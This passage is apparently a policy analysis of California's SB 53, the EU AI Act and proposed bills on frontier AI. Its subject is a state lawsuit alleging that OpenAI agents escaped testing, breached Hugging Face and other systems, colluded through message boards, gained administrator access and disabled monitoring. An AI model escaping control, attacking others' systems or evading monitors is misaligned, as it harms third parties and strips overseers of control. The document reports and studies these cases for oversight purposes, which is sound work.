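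The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, there is no known finding or lawsuit under SB 53 over the release. OpenAI maintains that it complied.

### What ambiguity does to enforcement

OpenAI wrote the rule it may have broken and was also the first to interpret it. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But courts also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, so that people have fair warning of what they must do. No court has decided which approach applies to a safety framework. Until one does, the Attorney General takes a considerable risk by suing over a disputed clause.

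If OpenAI's clarification narrowed the promise rather than explaining what its framework already meant, it may have been a material modification, and the 30-day rule would apply. That rule apparently lets a company act on a change before publishing it, so a company could rewrite an inconvenient promise on the day of a launch.

Ambiguity also makes the false-statement rule harder to enforce. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If a court later found that OpenAI had broken its framework, that statement would have been wrong, but OpenAI could argue that it had made the statement in good faith, based on a reasonable reading.

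Vague promises are harder to break, and it is also harder for the state to prove that a company broke them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation of SB 53 "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. His criticism is reasonable if the allegation is true, but the same freedom makes the allegation hard to prove.

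One advantage of the European system is that signatories of the Code submit their frameworks to the AI Office before releasing a model, so the Office can ask what an unclear clause means while the answer can still affect the release.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over cyberattacks by its agents, including the July breach of Hugging Face. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. None of the allegations has yet been tested at trial.

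In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He argues that the Hugging Face breach was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and that in the weeks before the breach it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

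Bonta says the breach was one of several incidents. He alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. He also describes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' health databases. In another incident, OpenAI's agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to its own critical systems.

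Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, these failures include the lack of a continuous monitoring system that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for.

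Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it refused to detail all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his demand that "far more is required".

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

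The first point has some support. Johnson notes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. But a common industry practice can still be unlawful, and the claim that OpenAI misled its customers depends on what OpenAI itself said.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is broadly a condition that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community.

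SB 53 is missing from the caption and from the opening account of the case. The remedies that Headwaters Wire lists from the full complaint also come from the older laws. Bonta therefore appears not to have made a separate claim under SB 53.

SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice. Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, and therefore the Unfair Competition Law, by failing to follow its framework. The allegation about missing monitoring would fit this argument well if the promise to monitor is part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow.

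The available penalties and orders differ considerably.

| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty | Orders to change conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None in the statute |
| Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property | $2,500 per violation, in public cases only | Injunction |
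| Public nuisance | Mainly public officials | None | Abatement, meaning that the defendant must end or repair the nuisance |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation, at up to $2,500 each. If it counted only 80 losses of control, each of the two defendants would owe at most $200,000; if it counted a million misled customers, each would owe at most $2.5 billion. Courts can set the amount far below the maximum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a companion law on false advertising, for many thousands of misleading marketing communications about medical implants.

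### Why the state may have chosen older laws

One explanation is that SB 53 does not cover most of what Bonta complains about. Cal OES had already said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. Companies must report losing control of a model only if somebody is hurt, so they probably did not have to report most of the 80 incidents either. The law also has no general requirement that companies keep models from attacking other people's computers during testing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring for break-ins while companies train and evaluate models, which would have been unnecessary if SB 53 already required it.

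SB 53's ban on false statements is also narrower than the older Unfair Competition Law. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers any misleading claim to customers about security.

But Bonta may have had other reasons, even if he believed that OpenAI had violated SB 53. He wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, but SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The older laws offer injunctions and abatement, and courts have applied them for decades. Nobody has litigated the meaning of a "frontier AI framework", so OpenAI could have spent years contesting it.

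A suit based on a general law is also safer from a challenge to state regulation of AI, because the law applies to every business. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

Bonta may also have made this choice because his evidence is incomplete. To prove that OpenAI violated its framework, he needs internal records of what the company did, and he alleges that OpenAI has withheld them. He could ask to add a claim under SB 53 once he obtains them.

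Florida had no equivalent of SB 53 when it sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT. Its Attorney General's Office also relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law. State attorneys general evidently use these laws routinely, so Bonta's choice alone is weak evidence that he thought SB 53 did not apply. The text of SB 53 is better evidence. A claim over the broken monitoring promise looks possible, but one over the attacks themselves would be much harder.

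### Stopping a dangerous model before it causes harm

Penalties may deter a company, but they apply only after a violation. Suppose Company A's tests in June 2027 show that its new model gives dangerous help with biology, and the company decides to release it on 15 September without a filter.

SB 53 doesn't let any California official order A to delay the release. Cal OES receives a summary of the internal-use assessments on 31 August but can only read it. If A's framework forbids the release, A violates SB 53 by going ahead, and the Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is about two hours' sales for a company with $4 billion in annual revenue.

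The Attorney General could try to act earlier under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop a company that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. A planned breach of the framework might qualify. But he would have to learn of the plan, gather evidence and persuade a judge within about two weeks if he started from the August summary. He may not see the summary at all, because SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES pass it on. If A's framework allows the release, he would also have to argue that releasing the model is unfair or a nuisance in itself, which is much harder.

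Bonta has some additional influence over OpenAI because a charity controls it and he oversees charities in California. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he obtained concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He has no such influence over a company with an ordinary corporate structure.

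On 12 November, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the aim as halting further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the same law as Bonta's suit. Private plaintiffs under this law must first show that they themselves lost money or property because of the practice, which will be difficult for these groups. A judge may also hesitate to decide an industry's future in a consumer protection case.

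In principle, the EU could stop A's release. The AI Office has known about the model since A's notification in March. It could demand the June test results, evaluate the model over the summer and require A to add a filter or keep the model off the European market. If A ignored such a measure, it would risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover.

The Office would have to ask for the results, because A does not have to volunteer them before the Model Report is due on release day. It would also need staff who could evaluate the model within weeks. A could also dispute whether Article 55 applies before a model is on the market, which is unsettled.

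If the Office waited for the Model Report, it could still restrict or withdraw the model after release. This would work for a model that runs on A's servers, but it would do little if A had published the weights.

Neither law offers a dependable way to stop a dangerous model while the company is only testing it, which is when the Hugging Face breach happened. OpenAI itself decided when to begin and end the two known pauses in 2026. It suspended some internal work on its model Astra after concluding that the model might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. In late September it announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended that pause on 1 October, the day after Bonta's subpoena.

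## Finding the risks that neither layer covers, and the proposed repairs

Some gaps in the two laws appear in a single step, such as counting compute or reporting an incident, while others become visible only when someone compares all the duties together.

### A grid for finding gaps

The grid below has a row for each source of risk and a column for each of the four layers of duty. It works best with a specific scenario, such as "an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model", rather than a broad category like "security risk". Which duties apply often depends on details like whether the company has released the model.

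1. Choose the row that fits the story. If two rows fit, use both.
2. In each column, check whether the duty applies to this company and this model on the day in question.
3. Check whether the duty deals with this cause of harm.
4. Write "covered" if both answers are clearly yes, and "not covered" if either is clearly no. Write "partly" if the duty deals with only some of the causes, or if the answer depends on the company's own wording, a disputed reading of the law or an official's decision.
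5. Note the provision that decides the answer, so that someone else can check it.

"Covered" means only that a duty applies, and it may still be weak. The grid assumes a large frontier developer that has signed the Code of Practice, except in the last row, where a small company has trained a dangerous model using 8 × 10^24 operations. It leaves out incident reports and penalties, which matter only after something has gone wrong. Section numbers refer to California's Business and Professions Code.

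| Source of risk | EU, company | EU, model | California, company | California, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One released model | Covered: Code, Commitments 1 and 4 | Covered: Article 55(1) | Covered: section 22757.12(a) | Covered: section 22757.12(c) |
| One unreleased model | Partly: Commitment 4 extends to use, but only for models within the Act | Partly: Article 52 requires notification, but lawyers dispute whether Article 55 applies yet | Covered: section 22757.12(a)(10) and (d) | Not covered: section 22757.12(c) applies only on deployment |
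| Several models or many agents together | Partly: Appendix 1 lists collusion between models but prescribes no test | Partly: Article 55(1) concerns each model | Partly: section 22757.11 includes some combined harm | Partly: section 22757.12(c) includes combined tests only if the framework does |
| The company's own conduct | Covered: Commitment 8 | Partly: Article 55(1)(d) deals only with security | Partly: section 22757.12(a)(9) lets the company describe its own governance | Not covered: section 22757.12(c) |
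| A company below the thresholds | Partly: only if the Commission designates the model | Partly: Article 51(1)(b) allows designation | Not covered: section 22757.11 | Not covered: section 22757.11 |

The grid describes a single moment, so it can miss risk that builds up over time. One way to catch that risk is to fill in the grid twice, once for the model as the company last reported on it and once for the model as it is today.

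### Models and agents in combination

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved agents built on two OpenAI models, one released and one not. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Testing one agent on its own would not have revealed this cooperation.

Numbers alone can change the risk. Suppose Tamarack finds that an agent running on T-4 tries to leave its test environment once in 10,000 runs. If Tamarack runs n agents independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is:

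1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

That is about 11 per cent for 1,200 agents and 63 per cent for 10,000. The agents in July were not independent, since hundreds followed messages that others had left. Once one agent finds a way out and tells the rest, the rate for a single agent is of little use in predicting what the group will do.

Combinations can also involve systems from different companies. An attacker might use one company's agent to plan and order supplies and another company's model for the biology. Each company could test its own model honestly and find the risk acceptable.

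Existing duties arguably already reach combined risks. SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to it, which implies that combined harm counts when the model did. The EU Code goes further and lists both "colluding" with other AI models and conflict between models among the sources of systemic risk.

This argument shows that a company can't ignore combinations, but neither law specifies which ones it must test. Tamarack would have to consider what T-4 could do with a small biology model, yet California would not require it to assess the biology model itself. Neither law requires competitors to test their models together. The AI Office is better placed to notice a dangerous pairing because it receives confidential files from many providers.

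### Many small updates

A company can also avoid reporting a large change by making it in small steps. Suppose Tamarack's framework calls for a new transparency report when an update raises T-4's score on a hacking test by at least five points. T-4 starts at 40, and each monthly update adds four points. After a year T-4 scores 88, and Tamarack has never had to file a new report.

If Tamarack instead compared each version with the last one it had reported on, it would report the second update, because the score would have risen by eight points, which exceeds the five-point trigger. This change of baseline would produce six reports over the year for the same 48-point rise, instead of none.

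SB 53 arguably requires the second method already. A developer must report on a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the existing model could mean the one in the last report. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty indefinitely by splitting up its changes. A court might well accept this reading. But the statute also requires each large developer to describe its own method in its framework, so a company that had published the first method and followed it would have a reasonable defence.

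The EU Code's six-monthly updates to Model Reports limit this problem for released models.

Unreleased versions are harder to cover. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that early versions had helped its staff improve the training of later ones (quoted in Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Hyperdimensional). A flaw in an early version could pass to later ones this way. Tests of the final version might find the flaw but might not show where it came from or which other models share it.

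### Staffing, incentives and leadership

Suppose Tamarack's safety team shrinks from 30 people to eight in one spring, while its executives' bonuses depend on releasing T-5 by December. The eight remaining staff test T-5 in a week and find nothing alarming. The transparency report and the Model Report are both accurate, but neither would necessarily mention the bonuses or the 22 people who left.

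OpenAI's breach involved a failure of this general kind, because the company missed the warning signs in May. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A file on the model can describe that behaviour, but it is unlikely to explain why the company left its monitoring accessible to the agents.

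Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, blames competition. "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind," he said of basic safety practices (quoted in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Adler has an interest in the matter because he co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, but Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pause commitment.

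The EU Code offers the best argument that existing rules already cover such failures. It requires signatories to give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and it lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Tamarack would struggle to defend either its bonuses or its depleted team under those terms. But such problems are hard to detect, because the AI Office may not learn how many people have left unless it asks.

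California's framework duty is weaker. Tamarack must describe the governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework, but a description such as "we maintain a dedicated safety team" remains true when the team has eight people.

General law can also apply to a company's conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta, for example, has sued OpenAI for nuisance, and Boone reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. But he sued four months after the breach. To prevent another breach, a regulator needs to know about the missing staff beforehand.

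### What lawmakers passed in 2026

No known 2026 act amended SB 53. But California passed AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A California Assembly analysis describes a commission that would develop the auditors' standards. Its members would include the Attorney General and representatives of workers and civil society.

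The new system does not yet add a company-level or model-level duty for frontier developers. As de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, it provides for certifying auditors but does not require any model to be audited. The state has until 1 January 2029 to get its full registry running. For now the cost falls mainly on the state and on would-be auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits. One obvious pitfall is that an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it.

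New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Like SB 53, they combine company-level safety frameworks with incident reports about particular models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days. It also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

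New York's most useful addition is probably a dedicated office, since someone has to read what companies file. But neither New York nor Illinois fixes the gap in incident reporting, because both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Arnold and Llerena worry that findings about internal models will be "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" rather than reaching the federal officials best placed to act on them.

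Because the three laws are similar, a company that already complies with SB 53 should face only modest extra costs. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, nonetheless attacked the RAISE Act's author, Alex Bores, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold back American AI. OpenAI instead backed the New York and Illinois laws as part of what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard.

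### OpenAI's proposal to cover training and testing

On 21 August 2026, ten days before California's legislative session ended, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

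This would add a model-level duty, because the developer would have to monitor each model it trains or tests. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, which would mainly be a company-level duty.

The narrow definition would leave out some of OpenAI's own incidents. The agents that took over a dormant German wiki in the spring stole nothing, and agents that disable their developer's monitoring do not necessarily touch anyone else's systems. A broader trigger, such as any unauthorised access to a system or any interference with monitoring, would cover both.

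OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed substantial computing power. The main objection to the new duty is that such costs would create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. Lawmakers could limit this problem by using the revenue threshold to apply the duty only to large frontier developers.

Some critics also doubted OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider* suggested that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He thinks lawmakers are not yet used to the idea that an unreleased model can do harm, and that OpenAI's statement helps convey it.

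Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has no known public position on the request. His spokesperson did not respond to Politico. His past bills suggest that he would accept tougher rules. SB 1047 required outside audits, and so did SB 53 until the September 2025 amendments.

In a Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give broader support for changing the law. They write that SB 53 should not be the final step, and that California needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI. They set these as goals for both layers but do not draft an amendment. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

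### State evaluators inside companies

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the most direct attempt to strengthen SB 53 on 7 December 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill, AB 1. It would add the following:

- a duty to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release
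- evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large frontier developers
- a broader definition of reportable incidents, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk
- power for Cal OES to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it
- stronger protection for whistleblowers

The assessments would be a model-level duty, and having evaluators would be a company-level one. An evaluator who works in Tamarack's offices could notice that the safety team had shrunk to eight people and ask why two models shared a test environment. This addresses the gap in coverage of company conduct better than another written report would, because the company does not choose what the evaluator sees there.

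The bill would also base the upper tier on spending instead of revenue. A company would be a large frontier developer if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Company B, which has $300 million in revenue but could raise and spend billions, would then face the heavier duties.

The emergency orders would fill a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified in 2025, when it argued that transparency alone is too slow when a catastrophe is about to happen. But the orders could also do harm, for example if an official misunderstood an incident and ordered a company to shut down a system that its engineers were using to contain the problem.

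Embedded evaluators would be expensive for the state, which would have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists. They would also see trade secrets. American bank supervisors already place examiners in the largest banks, with mixed results. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Embedded evaluators would likewise need California officials to act on their warnings.

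No company is known to have opposed AB 1 in the first day after its introduction. The trade groups that fought SB 53 are likely to oppose it, and they can use existing arguments for lighter rules. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. AB 1 partly addresses this concern by relying on evaluators' judgment, but that makes it harder for companies to know in advance what will satisfy the evaluators.

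### Limits on compute for self-improvement

On the same day, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Under the bill, the largest laboratories could devote only part of their compute to recursive self-improvement. The cap would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, and Cal OES would adjust it every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

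Large developers would also publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the reports would show how a company divides its computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Cal OES could limit the deployment of frontier models and require more research into their risks.

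These are company-level duties because they concern how a business divides its resources across all its models. They directly address the incentive Adler describes. Tamarack falls behind if it slows down alone, but loses much less if a rule also slows its main rivals. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web described the problem with voluntary restraint by asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

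However, a cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement lets the amount grow with a laboratory's total compute. If the cap is 20 per cent and the total doubles, the amount allowed for self-improvement doubles too. Cal OES would have to halve the cap to 10 per cent to hold that amount steady, which is a good reason for quarterly adjustments.

Deciding what counts as self-improvement would also be hard. A model that designs its successor's training run clearly counts, but it's less clear whether one that helps an engineer fix a bug in the training software does. Companies would have a reason to label borderline work as something else, so the evaluators would need detailed records of how each company used its chips.

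The biggest drawback would be slower progress, including on useful and defensive models. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued in August that people will need "really superior models" to fend off attacks by open-source systems only months behind the leaders. His argument weighs against slowing the leading laboratories, although he also wants a national law with a way to pause development. A sixth laboratory just outside the cap, or one abroad, could also use the delay to catch up.

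Bonta sponsors SB 27 and supports other bills in the group. Lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, and Governor Gavin Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have expressed support for new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One proposal would impose criminal penalties on developers whose models escape human control. These penalties could make some companies less willing to look for escapes unless lawmakers protect those that report promptly.

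### Auditors under the White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments instead. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. WilmerHale says the approach favours self-regulation over government oversight. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later.

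These company-level commitments address the part of the grid where California is weak. But the companies choose their own auditors and are due to hire them before they know the minimum standards. The cost to such large companies is small. Critics of self-regulation object that a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, as several have done with their safety frameworks.

California could make such a promise more reliable without new legislation. If OpenAI wrote into its SB 53 framework that an outside auditor would check its internal controls every year, it would have to keep that promise while the promise remained in the framework. If it only announced the audits, the ban on false statements would still apply to its statements about them if they concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

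### Replaying July 2026

The breach is a useful test of these measures because the main dates are public. The table covers a hypothetical case in which each measure was already in force by the spring of 2026.

| Measure | Likely effect on the breach |
|---|---|
| New York's and Illinois's laws | The same doubt about whether OpenAI had to report it, but a shorter deadline in New York if it did |
| AB 1405 and SB 813 | None, because they do not require an audit of the models or the tests |
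| Monitoring during training and testing | Might have stopped it, because OpenAI would have had to monitor the hacking tests |
| AB 1 | A report by 21 July, a risk assessment before internal use, and an evaluator who might have noticed the warning signs |
| SB 27 | Little, because a hacking test is not self-improvement |
| White House Accord | Uncertain, but an auditor might have found that monitoring did not extend to these tests |

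OpenAI's own proposal does well here, because the company estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach. A legal duty would not guarantee monitoring that good, but it would have made it much harder to leave these tests out altogether.

SB 27's power to limit deployment would probably not have helped either, because SB 53 does not treat internal use as deployment and OpenAI never planned to release the research model. SB 27 would need a broader definition of deployment to let Cal OES stop a dangerous internal test.

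AB 1's faster deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack a day after connecting it to its test. The bill could have mattered more in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet. If that counted as a reportable incident, Cal OES would have known about it about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. It could then have ordered OpenAI to hand over its records, including those from May that METR and Redwood Research did not get to examine.

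Europe had some of this information in July because OpenAI informed the Commission before going public. Arnold and Llerena point to a simple way to share it under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign authorities that have signed a confidentiality agreement. This would add no duty for companies, although they might object to more officials seeing their secrets. Sharing the information could have given American officials details that OpenAI's public statement left out, though it would not have prevented the breach.
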